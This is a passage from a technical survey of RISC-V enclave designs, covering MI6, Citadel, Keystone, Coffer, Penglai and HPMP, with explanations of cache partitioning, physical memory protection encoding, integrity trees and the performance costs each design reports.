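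MI6 keeps Sanctum's division of the cache into sets and also protects the queues around the cache. The cache uses a limited number of registers to track misses, so a program that fills them all delays other programs, and the delay reveals its activity. MI6 gives each core its own registers. It also limits their number, because one miss can cause two memory requests, a write and a read. If the memory controller accepts 24 requests per core, each core gets 12 registers, so the controller never has to refuse a request.

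Cores also compete to send requests to the cache. MI6 makes them take turns. On a four-core machine, core 0 may send a request only on every fourth cycle, and its slot stays empty if it has nothing to send. The memory controller has to answer every request after the same delay.

A program could still find traces of the program that previously used the same core in that core's private caches and branch predictor. A new instruction, `purge`, erases these traces in 512 cycles whenever an enclave starts or stops.

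Bourgeat and colleagues tested the costs with SPEC programs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the designer can reprogram:

| Change | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Erasing the core's state at every trap | 5.4% |
| Dividing the cache into sets | 7.4% |
| Dividing the miss registers | 3.2% |
| Taking turns at the cache | 8.5% |
| All four together | 16.4% |

With all four changes, the largest slowdown was 34.8%, for the gcc compiler. The slowdown from erasing came mostly from the branch predictor, which had to be retrained each time, and hardly at all from the 512 cycles. The processor's logic grew by about 2%, not counting large components such as the caches.

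These figures are approximations. The FPGA was too small for the planned 16-core machine, so the team imitated it on a single core, for example by adding eight cycles to each cache access to represent the wait for a turn. They did not measure the effect of a core sending many requests in a burst. The 16.4% also leaves out the monitor's slow, non-speculative mode, because the team assumed that enclaves seldom call the monitor. Programs that ran entirely in that mode took about three times as long.

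### Citadel: bringing back shared memory

Enclaves and virtual machines normally use shared memory to reach networks, disks and accelerators, so doing without it is a serious handicap. In *Citadel*, Drean, Gomez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) restored shared memory on a two-core processor derived from MI6. With a Spectre attack, they could read any of an enclave's private memory on an unprotected version of the processor, but they could not make the attack work on the finished design.

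Citadel's default setting, Safe mode, lets an enclave speculate freely on private memory but delays each access to shared memory until the processor is certain that the program needs it. Sanctum's private address range lets the processor tell private from shared memory by the virtual address alone, without a page table lookup, which could itself leak information.

The delay slows code that uses shared memory heavily. Copying a block of shared memory took 73% longer in Safe mode, and reading it at random took 430% longer. For such code, programmers can switch on Burst mode, in which the processor may guess only that the program continues with the next instruction in sequence. An analysis tool checks beforehand that this guess cannot expose a secret in that piece of code. Programmers can also leave Burst mode off without weakening security. With Burst mode, both tests ran about as fast as with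 private memory.

Drean and colleagues also tested private inference, using a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The enclave received 1,024 encrypted requests through shared memory, decrypted and classified them, and returned encrypted answers. This took 3.5% longer than the same program without protection.

In a second test, the network's weights were in shared memory, as one might do with a public model too large for the enclave. The slowdown was 175% in Safe mode alone and 4.8% after a three-line code change to use Burst mode. The operating system could not read the requests but could tamper with the weights.

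The results show that a defence against Spectre need not slow programs much. They are weak evidence about large models, because encryption and decryption took more than half the time of each request and the processor ran on an FPGA at 30 MHz. Citadel also does not hide how long an enclave takes to finish, which can depend on a secret. Turning off speculation entirely to protect a cryptographic library from this timing leak made the library almost ten times slower.

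Citadel also lets memory regions have different amounts of cache. Dividing its 1 MB cache equally among 64 regions slowed a cryptographic library by 67.8%. Giving the enclave 256 KB and each unused region only 1 KB reduced the slowdown to 0.08%. Changing the allocation takes about 500,000 cycles on average, and no enclave may run during that time.

### Dividing the cache by sets or by ways

Keystone and CURE divide the cache by ways instead of sets. Each set in a 16-way cache has 16 places for lines, called ways, and an enclave can receive some of the ways in every set. This does not affect the layout of memory, so an enclave's share of cache does not depend on where its data is. But a cache has far fewer ways than sets, which limits how many enclaves can have their own share at once.

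Lee and colleagues implemented Keystone's cache partitioning on a commercial board, using a feature of its cache controller. The monitor flushes the enclave's cache ways when the enclave starts and returns them to the operating system when it pauses. In Sanctum, a paused enclave keeps its cache sets, which wastes cache space but avoids the flush.

CURE assigns cache ways to individual enclaves, whereas Keystone assigns them to cores. In CURE's basic protection mode, an enclave can read only its own cached lines but can still evict those of others, so an attacker can detect contention. The strict mode reserves ways for a single enclave.

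| Design | What an enclave receives | Share in the test | Slowdown from sharing less cache | Test platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctum | Sets, tied to its memory | 1/4 of 8 MB | Under 3% for most memory-intensive programs | Simulator |
| MI6 | Sets, plus its own miss registers and turns | 1 MB of an imagined 16 MB | 7.4% on average | FPGA |
| Citadel | Sets, in adjustable amounts | 1/4 of 1 MB | 0.08% in one test | FPGA |
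| Keystone | Ways, while it runs | 8 of 16 ways | From none to 128% | Commercial board |
| CURE | Ways, for as long as it needs them | 1 of 16 ways | 0.18% to 9.1% | Simulator |

The slowdowns can't be used to rank the designs. The Keystone and CURE evaluations both used miniz, a compression program, on platforms with 2 MB of shared cache. Miniz slowed by 128% when limited to half the cache on Keystone's board, and by 7.2% when limited to a sixteenth of it in CURE's simulator. However, CURE's simulated cores had private caches twice as large as those on Keystone's board, and the platforms differed in other ways too.

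Researchers also disagree about whether CURE stops speculative attacks. Bahmani and colleagues argue that it stops the known ones by flushing each core's private caches and disabling hyperthreading, the feature that lets two programs share a core. Drean and colleagues list CURE as vulnerable, along with Sanctum and Keystone. CURE's prototype used in-order Rocket cores, so its experiments cannot show which view is right.

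CoVE's threat model includes cache contention, poisoned branch predictors and page-fault tracking, according to Sahita and colleagues. A supervisor domain is a context, such as an operating system or hypervisor, with its own hardware-enforced memory. The drafts for these domains use quality-of-service controls to manage shared resources. Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference show an M-mode register that lets trusted software enforce these controls for each domain.

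Such controls limit the use of shared resources only if the chip's designer builds a cache that obeys them. Even then, they may not isolate programs from one another. Bourgeat and colleagues point out that Intel's comparable feature divides the cache's ways but lets programs share the records that determine which line to evict next, and these records can leak access patterns.

*PRISM* (2026), a proposal for lightweight enclaves, leaves side-channel protection out of its isolation hardware because a fixed defence may later prove incomplete. Sanctum's history gives this reasoning some support, since Spectre appeared two years after Sanctum was designed. PRISM relies on enclave software instead, for example on code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. But Drean and colleagues doubt that anyone will rewrite operating systems or Python libraries this way, and a confidential virtual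 machine under CoVE contains a whole operating system.

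## Physical memory protection registers and Keystone

Keystone runs on existing RISC-V processors without modification, whereas Sanctum, MI6 and Citadel need new circuits. Keystone isolates enclaves with physical memory protection (PMP), which most of these processors already have, and does the rest in software.

### How PMP decides whether to allow an access

PMP is a numbered list of rules about physical addresses. Every hart has its own list, and only M-mode software can read or change it. Under RISC-V International's *Machine-Level ISA, Version 1.13*, a hart can have up to 64 entries. Each entry consists of an address register and an 8-bit configuration register with these fields:

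- R, W and X are one bit each and give permission to read, write and execute.
- A is two bits and sets how the entry matches addresses.
- L is one bit and locks the entry.

The A field has four settings:

| A | Name | Addresses that match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | OFF | None |
| 1 | TOR (top of range) | From the address in the previous entry's address register up to, but not including, the address in this one |
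| 2 | NA4 | One aligned group of 4 bytes |
| 3 | NAPOT (naturally aligned power of two) | A block of 8 bytes or more whose size is a power of two and whose start is a multiple of that size |

For every access from S-mode or U-mode, the hart takes the physical address, after any translation, and finds the lowest-numbered entry that matches, which alone determines whether the access is allowed. If entry 2 allows a read and entry 3 forbids it, the read succeeds. The matching entry must also cover the whole access. If entry 0 covers only bytes 0xC to 0xF, an 8-byte load from 0x8 fails, even if entries 0 and 1 both allow reads.

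If no entry matches, the access fails in S-mode and U-mode but succeeds in M-mode. On a hart with PMP, an operating system therefore cannot use any memory until M-mode software grants it some.

Setting an entry's L bit makes the entry restrict M-mode too and locks it until the hart resets, though Smepmp changes these rules. Locking a TOR entry also locks the address register before it, because software could otherwise move the bottom of the range.

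The hart applies the same checks when it reads page tables, so a hostile kernel gains nothing by pointing the hart to page tables inside an enclave's memory. The hart may store the result of a PMP check in the TLB along with the translation. After changing a PMP entry, M-mode software must therefore execute the SFENCE.VMA instruction, which flushes the stored results.

### Encoding a 64 GiB region

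On a 64-bit hart, an address register holds bits 2 to 55 of a physical address, which amounts to the address divided by 4. In NAPOT mode, the same register also gives the size of the region, through the number of 1s at its lower end. No 1s means 8 bytes, and each further 1 doubles the size. The region starts at a multiple of its size, so the low bits of its starting address are always zero and the encoding can reuse them. This gives the formula:

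address register = base ÷ 4 + (size ÷ 8 − 1)

Take a region of 64 GiB that starts at 64 GiB. The base and the size are both 2³⁶, or 0x1000000000 in hexadecimal.

1. The base divided by 4 is 2³⁴, or 0x400000000.
2. The size divided by 8, minus 1, is 2³³ − 1, or 0x1FFFFFFFF.
3. The sum is 0x5FFFFFFFF.

In binary, 0x5FFFFFFFF is 10 followed by 33 ones. When the hart checks an address, it ignores the 33 ones and the 0 above them, and compares the remaining bits, which equal 1, with bits 36 and up of the address. The address 0x1234567890 matches because its upper bits also equal 1, while 0x2000000000 does not because its upper bits equal 2. The region runs from 0x1000000000 to 0x1FFFFFFFFF.

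The configuration register for this region is 0x1F with all three permissions and 0x18 with none, so a monitor can grant or revoke access to all 64 GiB by changing three bits.

In TOR mode, the same region needs 0x400000000 in the previous address register and 0x800000000 in its own. TOR uses an extra address register but allows any start and size. For example, a 64 GiB region that starts at 96 GiB needs TOR because 96 is not a multiple of 64.

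### Building enclaves from PMP entries

When the machine boots, Keystone's monitor sets the first entry to cover its own memory with no permissions and the last entry to cover all memory with every permission. The first entry takes priority, so the operating system can use everything except the monitor's memory.

To create an enclave, the operating system finds a contiguous block of memory and calls the monitor. The monitor checks that the block does not overlap its own memory or another enclave, then covers it with a new entry that has no permissions. From then on the operating system cannot read or change the block.

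When a hart enters the enclave, the monitor grants the permissions in the enclave's entry and withdraws the operating system's access to everything else. It reuses the last entry for a buffer that the enclave shares with its host application. When the hart leaves the enclave, the monitor reverses these changes. With 16 entries and two enclaves, the list looks like this:

| Entry | Covers | While the operating system runs | While enclave 1 runs |
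|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The monitor | No access | No access |
| 1 | Enclave 1 | No access | Full access |
| 2 | Enclave 2 | No access | No access |
| 3 to 14 | Nothing yet | Off | Off |
| 15 | All memory, or enclave 1's shared buffer while it runs | Full access | Access to the buffer only |

If a hostile kernel maps a page of enclave 1 and reads it, entry 1 matches before entry 15 and the load traps. If a hostile enclave 1 reads the kernel's memory, no entry matches, so that load traps too.

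The enclave's life cycle otherwise resembles Sanctum's, but Keystone's monitor signs attestations itself, a risk that Sanctum avoids with its signing enclave. Lee and colleagues do not protect the monitor against timing attacks, leaving that to existing software techniques or the hardware's manufacturer.

### Keeping the harts in step

Each hart has its own PMP entries, so if the monitor changed them on only one hart, the operating system could still read the new enclave from the others. The monitor therefore interrupts every other hart, and the monitor code on each removes access to the enclave's block. In Keystone's documentation, this step comes before the monitor hashes the enclave. Otherwise, a program on another hart could alter a page after the monitor had hashed it.

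The monitor interrupts all the harts only when it creates or destroys an enclave, not when a hart enters or leaves one. If enclave 1 runs on hart 2, only hart 2's list grants access to it. The lists on the other harts still deny access, so the operating system can keep running there. Lee and colleagues found that the interrupts made creating and destroying an enclave noticeably slow on a four-core board, whereas a switch into or out of an enclave took about 1,800 cycles, or 1.8 microseconds.

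### A small kernel inside each enclave

Each Keystone enclave has its own S-mode runtime, whereas a Sanctum enclave runs entirely in U-mode. Running the runtime in S-mode is safe for the rest of the machine because PMP restricts S-mode as strictly as U-mode. The monitor also sets a timer before it enters an enclave, so a hostile runtime cannot occupy the hart indefinitely.

The runtime handles the enclave's page faults and manages its page tables, which are in the enclave's own memory. This hides the enclave's page accesses from the operating system, as in Sanctum, but does not require a modified page walker.

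Lee and colleagues wrote a runtime called Eyrie, with optional modules that developers choose when they compile it:

| Part of Eyrie | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Minimum runtime | 1,800 |
| Handling system calls | 450 |
| Calling functions in the host application | 300 |
| Passing file operations to the operating system | 300 |
| Managing free memory | 300 |
| Moving pages out of the enclave and back | 300 |
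| Growing the enclave | 100 |
| Support for the C library | 50 |

An enclave that only computes on data already in its memory can leave out most of these, which makes its TCB smaller. A program that reads files needs more of them. The enclave application cannot access the shared buffer, so Eyrie copies each request into it, the host application passes the request to the operating system, and Eyrie copies the result back. The operating system may return a false result to confuse the program, which is called an Iago attack. Lee and colleagues assume that the runtime and the application check for this.

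Developers can also replace the runtime completely. The team ported the seL4 microkernel to run inside an enclave by changing 290 lines.

The defences are adjustable too. Lee and colleagues give the example of a sensor that signs its measurements. The signing code has a secret key, so it runs in an enclave with its own share of the cache. The sensor's driver handles only public measurements, so a basic enclave is enough and leaves more cache for other programs.

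In the 2020 version, the M-mode software had 10,700 lines, of which 1,600 were the monitor's baseline. The rest was cryptography, boot and trap-handling code, and support for one board. With the largest version of Eyrie, the TCB was about 15,000 lines, not counting the application. This total depends heavily on the firmware. The team used the Berkeley Boot Loader, which is far smaller than the version of OpenSBI that Kuhne and colleagues examined.

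### The 2020 evaluation

Lee and colleagues ran Keystone on the HiFive Unleashed, a commercial board with four in-order cores at 1 GHz, without changing the hardware. They also ran it on an emulator and on three open-source cores on FPGAs, including the out-of-order BOOM. The performance figures below come from the HiFive board, which had no hardware root of trust or random number generator, so the team simulated both in software.

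| Test | Cost of running in an enclave |
|---|---|
| Processor and memory benchmarks (Beebs, CoreMark, RV8) | Within 0.7% either way, excluding creation and destruction |
| Writing files (IOZone) | 36.2% lower throughput on average |
| Reading files (IOZone) | 40.9% lower throughput on average |
| Image recognition with nine Torch models | From 3.12% faster to 7.35% slower |
| Training and testing a tiny neural network on seL4 | 0.36% slower than seL4 without Keystone |

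PMP adds almost no overhead while a program computes, because the hart does the checks in hardware. File operations are slow mainly because of the extra copy through the shared buffer and the fixed overhead of each call.

Starting an enclave is slow. The monitor's unoptimised SHA-3 code took about 2 million cycles, or 2 milliseconds, to check and hash each page. At that rate, the largest program in the image-recognition test, at 140 MB, would take about 70 seconds to start. A hardware hash engine would make this much faster. Umezawa, Saiki and Kimura were still working on reducing the time for this step five years later, in *Enclave Application Cache for RISC-V Keystone* (2025).

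The image-recognition models had between 62,000 and 36.5 million parameters and used up to 570 MB of memory. LeNet, the smallest, ran faster in the enclave because Keystone loaded the whole program beforehand, which avoided page faults during the run. Densenet, which has 910 layers, slowed down the most because it requests memory very often and Eyrie handles these requests more slowly than Linux does.

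The program sizes match the size of the models' parameters at four bytes each, so the weights were evidently in the programs, which the operating system loaded and could read. The test therefore measures the overhead of protecting a user's images and detecting a tampered model, but it does not demonstrate a complete way to keep a model's weights secret.

All of this ran on the processor, without an accelerator. Eyrie supports several threads, but the monitor did not yet let an enclave run on more than one core at a time.

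The team also tested a defence against an attacker who probes the memory chips. The enclave ran in 1 MB of on-chip memory, and Eyrie encrypted any pages that it moved to main memory. Programs that fitted on the chip did not slow down. For larger programs the cost was severe:

| Program | Slowdown with paging | Slowdown with paging and encryption |
|---|---|---|
| sha512 | None | None |
| miniz | 80% | 616% |
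| aes | 1,471% | 4,553% |
| qsort | 12,446% | 26,832% |
| primes | 65,476% | Not finished after about 10 hours |

The primes program reads a 4 MB buffer in random order, so nearly every access causes a page fault. For a program with gigabytes of data, this defence is unusable without hardware encryption.

### Why the entries run out

Every enclave needs at least one PMP entry for as long as it exists, even while paused. The monitor and the operating system need one each, so a hart with N entries supports at most N − 2 enclaves. That is 14 enclaves with 16 entries and 62 with the maximum of 64. Many boards have fewer entries. The hardware survey in *COFFER* (Ren, Chen et al., 2025) lists three commercial boards with eight entries each, which leaves room for six enclaves.

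These limits assume that each enclave fits in a NAPOT region. An enclave that needs 33 GiB would have to take 64 GiB. A TOR region can match the enclave's exact size, but a separate TOR region occupies two address registers. If every enclave used a separate TOR region, the limit would fall to seven enclaves with 16 entries and three with eight.

Each entry also covers only one contiguous block. An operating system that has run for some time may have plenty of free memory but no single free block large enough for an enclave. The enclave can use several blocks, but each takes another entry.

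Growing an enclave is hard for the same reason. Keystone's monitor can extend an entry if the memory directly after the block is free, but another enclave may be there. With NAPOT, the 64 GiB region at 64 GiB cannot double in place even if the memory after it is free, because a 128 GiB region must start at a multiple of 128 GiB. The only such region that contains it starts at 0 and would also cover the 64 GiB below.

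Lee and colleagues suggest placing enclaves side by side so that several can share an entry. The operating system then cannot reclaim an enclave's memory until all the later enclaves are gone. They also suggest using a hypervisor's second address translation to collect scattered blocks into one range, which requires a processor with the hypervisor extension.

### Coffer: thousands of enclaves on the same hardware

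Coffer, a monitor by Ren and colleagues, removes the limit without new hardware. They observed that Keystone runs out of entries only while the operating system is running, because the operating system's list needs a separate entry to block each enclave, while an enclave needs one entry to open its own memory.

Coffer instead treats the operating system like another enclave. The operating system gets one contiguous region, with a single entry that allows access to it. Enclaves take their memory from a separate reserved pool. No entry covers the pool while the operating system runs, so the hart denies access by default. At each switch, the monitor loads the entries for whichever runs next, so the number of entries no longer limits the number of enclaves. If the operating system needs more memory, it takes some from the edge of the pool after the monitor moves any enclave data out of the way.

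To support scattered memory, the monitor keeps a list of each enclave's regions, which can include more regions than the PMP registers can hold. It loads as many as fit. When the enclave accesses an address outside the loaded regions, the access traps, and the monitor looks up the address in the list. If the address is in one of the enclave's regions, the monitor loads that region in place of the least recently used one, and the enclave continues.

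A naive version of this is far too slow. Suppose a hart has four free entries and runs a loop whose code is in one region and whose data is in four others. Each pass needs all five regions, so the monitor evicts each region before the loop returns to it, and every pass causes five traps. Ren and colleagues reserve at least one entry for code, which reduces the number of traps to four per pass.

They gain more on processors that store PMP results in the TLB. After a trap, Coffer flushes only the TLB entry that caused it. Translations for the enclave's other regions stay usable after their PMP entries are removed, so the TLB in effect extends the list. The specification calls for a full flush after a PMP change, but Coffer can skip it here because all the stored results still agree with the enclave's own list. It does a full flush when that list changes or the hart switches to another enclave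 or the operating system. The argument is sound, but the speed depends on the processor storing PMP results in the TLB. The specification permits this but does not require it, and the D1 Nezha, one of the boards in the survey, does not support it.

Ren and colleagues measured Coffer on the HiFive Unmatched, a four-core board with 16 GB of memory and eight PMP entries:

- With 2,048 enclaves running the same hash program, the overhead was within 1% of the time for a single enclave.
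- In a worst case where no two of an enclave's pages were adjacent, the overhead was at most 3% with both optimisations. Without them, several tests that normally took less than 10 seconds did not finish in an hour.
- Neural network inference with the Darknet framework was at most 5% slower than on Linux, and the SQLite database was 4% to 15% slower.

Available memory still limits the number of Coffer's "unlimited" enclaves. Coffer allocates memory in 2 MB blocks, so a 16 GB machine could hold at most about 8,000 enclaves, even if the operating system used no memory.

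The drawback is that Coffer's monitor does more than Keystone's. Keystone's monitor checks decisions that other software makes, while Coffer's also allocates memory, moves enclaves and edits their page tables, all in M-mode. Coffer adds a modest amount of code, about 2,200 lines on top of nearly 15,000 lines of OpenSBI. Its threat model excludes side channels, physical attacks and DMA. Coffer convincingly addresses the shortage of PMP entries, but not the other gaps in PMP.

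### Keystone's maintenance status

Keystone is no longer an active project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation group that supports open-source work in confidential computing. The consortium accepted Keystone in 2021 (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2021). According to a consortium newsletter, the technical committee moved Keystone in June 2026 to emeritus status, a category for projects at or near the end of their active life (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2026).

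In a project description from early 2025, Lee and colleagues wrote that they were still trying to make Keystone production-ready, and that nobody had designed or manufactured a hardware root of trust specifically for it. Measured boot depends on a hardware root of trust. Keystone's *Getting Started* page recommends the software only for research and warns that it is neither mature nor formally verified.

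Keystone's code remains open source, and the Dorami and Miralis teams both built on it. Ren and colleagues have submitted a roughly 700-line version of Coffer's PMP method to the project. Anyone who deploys Keystone now will probably have to maintain it themselves. They would also have to solve problems that Wilde and colleagues found still unsolved across RISC-V enclaves in March 2026, such as updating an enclave securely or moving it to another machine.

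## Penglai's page-by-page isolation and memory integrity

Penglai, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supports as many enclaves as Coffer but uses a different method. Feng and colleagues isolate individual 4 KiB pages by controlling writes to page tables, so the number of PMP registers no longer limits the number of enclaves. They also added hardware that encrypts memory and detects tampering with the memory chips.

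### Guarded page tables

With address translation on, software can reach a physical page only if a page table maps some virtual address to it. An ordinary kernel writes its own page tables, so it can map any page it likes. Penglai's guarded page table prevents this by letting only the M-mode monitor write to the pages that hold page tables. The kernel still decides which memory each program gets, but it has to call the monitor to update the page tables.

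Suppose a program needs memory at virtual page 0x5:

1. The kernel picks a free physical page, 0x83, and asks the monitor to map 0x5 to it.
2. The monitor looks up page 0x83 in its record of page owners.
3. The page belongs to the operating system, so the monitor writes the entry.
4. The program uses the page. The hart translates the address as usual, without involving the monitor.

Suppose physical page 0x2F1 belongs to an enclave and a hostile kernel tries to read it. If the kernel requests a mapping, the monitor refuses because an enclave owns the page. If the kernel tries to write the entry itself, the store traps. The kernel could also try to build a new page table in ordinary memory and point the hart to it, or turn translation off and use physical addresses. Either method would bypass the protected tables, so the monitor must also control which table the hart uses.

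Before the monitor gives a page to an enclave, it must remove any page-table entry that still maps the page for the operating system and, as with Sanctum's regions, clear old translations from the TLBs.

Penglai keeps its record of page owners in memory, where it can cover every page, so an enclave can consist of scattered pages and grow one page at a time. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the guarded page table slowed memory-intensive programs such as Redis by 5% and had a negligible effect on the RV8 and CoreMark processor benchmarks. The prototype ran thousands of enclaves at once.

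Michaud and colleagues point out that Penglai's special hardware makes it harder to deploy than designs that need only PMP. A second version, Penglai-TVM, avoids the need for special hardware, at least for the guarded page table. Penglai's overview page describes it as a pure software implementation. It is named after Trapped Virtual Memory, a standard RISC-V setting that causes a trap to M-mode whenever S-mode software tries to change the register that selects the page table. The monitor can then reject a table that it does not control, or an attempt to turn translation off.

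Other systems have used similar methods. *HyperEnclave* (2022) describes the usual software technique on machines without hardware support, which is to write-protect the page tables so that each update traps and a hypervisor can check it. In *NACRE* (2026), Linux allocates pages and prepares page-table entries for protected programs, but only the monitor can put those entries into effect. Linux keeps direct control of the upper half of the top-level table.

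Page tables are stored in memory, so they are vulnerable to Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A single flipped bit can change the physical page number in an entry from 0x83 to 0x93. If page 0x93 belongs to an enclave, the attacker has a mapping to it that the monitor never approved. *Dep-TEE* (Pan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) criticises Penglai-TVM for this weakness. Devices bypass the harts' page tables, so Penglai needs a separate filter for DMA.

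### Memory encryption and replay attacks

An attacker who can attach a probe to the memory bus can bypass the page table and read data on its way to the memory chips, alter it, or swap the contents of two addresses. In a memory-aliasing attack, two physical addresses lead to the same memory cells, so a rule that blocks one address does not block the other. *PRISM* cites published work on such attacks, including one against RISC-V's PMP.

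The usual defence against reading is to encrypt data as it leaves the processor. *Efficient Distributed Secure Memory with Migratable Merkle Tree* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the common method, counter-mode encryption. The memory controller keeps a counter for each small block of memory and increments it at every write. It encrypts the block's address and counter with a secret key to produce a string of bits called the pad, then combines the pad with the data by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 wherever the two bits differ.

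If the data is 1011 and the pad is 0110, the controller stores 1101. To read the data, it XORs 1101 with the same pad and gets 1011 back. The counter changes at the next write, so even the same data produces a different stored value. The controller can calculate the pad while the data is on its way from memory, so only the XOR adds delay.

Encryption alone does not reveal tampering, so the controller also stores a message authentication code (MAC), a hash that depends on a secret key. An attacker who changes the encrypted data cannot calculate a matching MAC, but can still replace a block and its MAC with older copies.

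Suppose an enclave allows three guesses at a PIN and keeps the number of remaining guesses in memory. The attacker copies the encrypted block, its counter and its MAC while three guesses remain. After two wrong guesses, the attacker restores the copies. They pass every check because the processor wrote them all, and the enclave again allows three guesses. The attacker can try every possible PIN by repeating this replay attack.

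To detect replays, the processor must store some information about the current contents of memory where an attacker cannot change it. The chip has too little room for all the counters, so an integrity tree, or Merkle tree, protects them in levels. Each node holds several counters and a hash that depends on those counters and on one counter in the node above. Writing a block increments its counter, the matching counter in the next node up, and so on to the root, which never leaves the chip.

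If the attacker now restores the old PIN block and its old counter node, that node's hash no longer matches the counter above it. Restoring the node above as well only moves the mismatch up a level, and the attacker cannot restore the root.

Early integrity trees hashed the data itself. *The Secure Machine* (2018) explains that a tree over the counters, with a separate MAC for each block of data, is much smaller and gives the same protection. It also explains that the processor rarely has to check a read all the way to the root, because it trusts nodes already in its cache and can stop at the first one it reaches.

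### A tree for 512 GB

Large memories still need large trees. In the layout from Feng and colleagues' 2023 paper, each lowest-level node holds 64 counters and each higher-level node holds 32. If blocks and nodes are both 64 bytes, each lowest-level node covers 4 KiB of data. A 512 GB memory then needs 8 GB for the lowest level alone, and the tree has six levels below the root. With nothing in the cache, the processor has to read six nodes to verify a single block.

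Intel ran into this problem with SGX. According to *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024), the original SGX had an integrity tree but could protect only 128 to 256 MB, partly because verification takes longer as the tree gets deeper. Intel's newer server version protects up to 512 GB but has no tree and does not detect replays.

Feng and colleagues split Penglai's mountable Merkle tree into a root tree and many subtrees, each covering part of the memory. The processor stores the roots of in-use subtrees on the chip. When an enclave reads a block covered by one of these subtrees, the processor verifies the block only up to that subtree's root. If the block belongs to another subtree, the processor first mounts that subtree by fetching its root and checking it against the root tree. This design let the prototype protect up to 512 GB of memory.

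Mounting a subtree is slow, and so is verifying a block when the cache holds few of the tree's nodes. Sunny and colleagues modelled the mountable tree in a simulator with one out-of-order core, an 8 MB cache and room for 32 subtree roots, and ran the SPEC CPU 2017 benchmarks:

| Simulated design | Loss of performance from the tree alone | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original SGX, 128 MB of protected memory | 17% | 83% |
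| Penglai, 512 GB of protected memory | 34% | 34% |

Penglai's tree has twice the overhead of SGX's because it is larger. SGX still loses far more performance overall because it has to move pages in and out of its small protected area. The figure for Penglai is only a rough guide, since it comes from a competitor's model and not from the prototype. Sunny and colleagues designed SecScale to replace Penglai and found it 10% faster. SecScale lets a program use data before verification finishes, on the grounds that the machine will have to shut down anyway if verification fails.

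Feng and colleagues report a 5% overhead for Redis, which comes from the guarded page table and does not include the integrity tree. A tenant who wants protection from both the operating system and someone with a bus probe incurs the overhead of both mechanisms.

Subtrees can also help enclaves on different machines exchange data. Normally the sender decrypts the data from memory and encrypts it again for the network, and the receiver does the reverse. In the 2023 design by Feng and colleagues, the sender transmits the encrypted memory as it is, together with its subtree, and the receiver mounts the subtree. In a Gem5 simulation, transfers were up to 13 times as fast as with AES processor instructions, and distributed applications improved by 12% to 58%.

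RISC-V's guidance on supervisor domains, by contrast, leaves memory encryption to each platform, so a manufacturer could provide no encryption, encryption without replay protection, or a full integrity tree like Penglai's. Encryption without replay protection seems the most likely choice for servers, judging by the rest of the industry. In the comparison by Sunny and colleagues, the original SGX is the only commercial system that detects replays, while AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA do not.

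### Starting an enclave from a template

Penglai's designers had serverless computing in mind, where customers supply short functions that the provider runs on demand. Ordinary enclaves are poorly suited to this because every launch copies and measures the whole program again (*Cerberus*, 2022). At the speed of Keystone's monitor in 2020, a 10 MB function would take about 5 seconds to start, even if it ran for only a tenth of a second.

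Penglai does this work once for each program. In its tutorial, a host application loads a program into a shadow enclave, which serves as a template. The monitor measures the template in advance, and each request then gets a new enclave made from it. The method resembles `fork`, the Unix system call that duplicates a running process. Feng and colleagues report that it made initialising secure memory about a thousand times faster, and that real applications such as MapReduce, a framework for processing large data sets, ran up to 3.6 times as fast.

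Like any initial image, the template must not contain secrets. If it contained the state of a random number generator, all its copies would generate the same "random" keys.

Other designs also avoid the repeated work. *Confidential Serverless Made Efficient with Plug-In Enclaves* traces the slow start of SGX enclaves to a rule that they cannot share memory, and proposes regions that several enclaves can map but none can change. For Keystone, Umezawa and colleagues keep a program's memory image and hash in a secure area after its first run. This cache needs no separate loading step, but the first request is still slow.

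### Permission tables and the hybrid design

Arm's CCA, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP instead let the operating system or hypervisor write its own page tables, and they check the resulting physical address against a second table that records the permissions or owner of each page. The operating system or hypervisor can then update a page table without calling a monitor, but each TLB miss requires extra work.

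Du, Yang and colleagues, in *Accelerating Extra Dimensional Page Walks for Confidential Computing* (2023), counted the memory references needed for a load on a RISC-V processor with three-level page tables. Without a permission table, a load needs four references, one for each level of the page table and one for the data. With a two-level permission table, the processor needs two more references to check each of those four addresses, for a total of twelve. Six of the eight added references, or 75%, are for checking the addresses of page-table pages.

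Their hybrid design, HPMP, removes these six. The kernel keeps all its page-table pages in one contiguous region, and a single PMP entry covers it, so checking an address there takes no memory reference. The permission table covers ordinary data, which can be anywhere. Virtual machines gain even more, because their two stages of translation multiply the references:

| Isolation method | Ordinary program | Program in a virtual machine |
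|---|---|---|
| No permission table | 4 | 16 |
| Permission table | 12 | 48 |
| Hybrid | 6 | 24, or 18 if the guest also groups its page tables |

These are the most references a load can need. Processors keep recently used page-table entries in small caches, so a load often needs fewer.

HPMP needs no new registers. A previously unused bit in a PMP entry's configuration register makes the hart look up permissions in a table, and the next entry's address register holds the table's location. One table covers 16 GB. For an address 0x0A3C5010 bytes into that range, the hart reads entry 5 of the top-level table, which leads to a second-level table. Entry 60 of that table holds the permissions of 16 neighbouring pages, and the hart uses those for page 5. With 16 PMP entries, the tables can cover up to 128 GB, and with 64 entries up to 512 GB. Larger memories would need a third level.

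The kernel sends the monitor hints about which regions to keep in registers, but the monitor sets the permissions. Bad hints from a hostile kernel therefore only slow the machine down. The changes to Linux came to about 700 lines.

Du and colleagues tested HPMP on FireSim, a simulator that runs the processor's design on FPGAs and counts every clock cycle. They used the in-order Rocket core and the out-of-order BOOM core. On BOOM, a load took 39% to 91% longer with a permission table than with PMP registers alone if the translation was not in the TLB. HPMP removed between 23% and 73% of the extra cost. If the translation was in the TLB, all three methods were equally fast, because the TLB also stored the permission. The slowdowns for larger tasks on BOOM, again compared with PMP registers, were:

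| Task | Permission table | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Serverless functions (FunctionBench) | 5.5% to 20.3% | 3.5% on average |
| Redis | 10.8% to 31.8% | 4.5% on average |
| Starting a new program in Linux | 40% | 9% |

The permission table slowed graph-processing programs, which mainly compute, by only 5.2% on average. The team ran these tests without a cache for permission-table entries. A commercial processor would probably have one, which should narrow the gap between the two methods.

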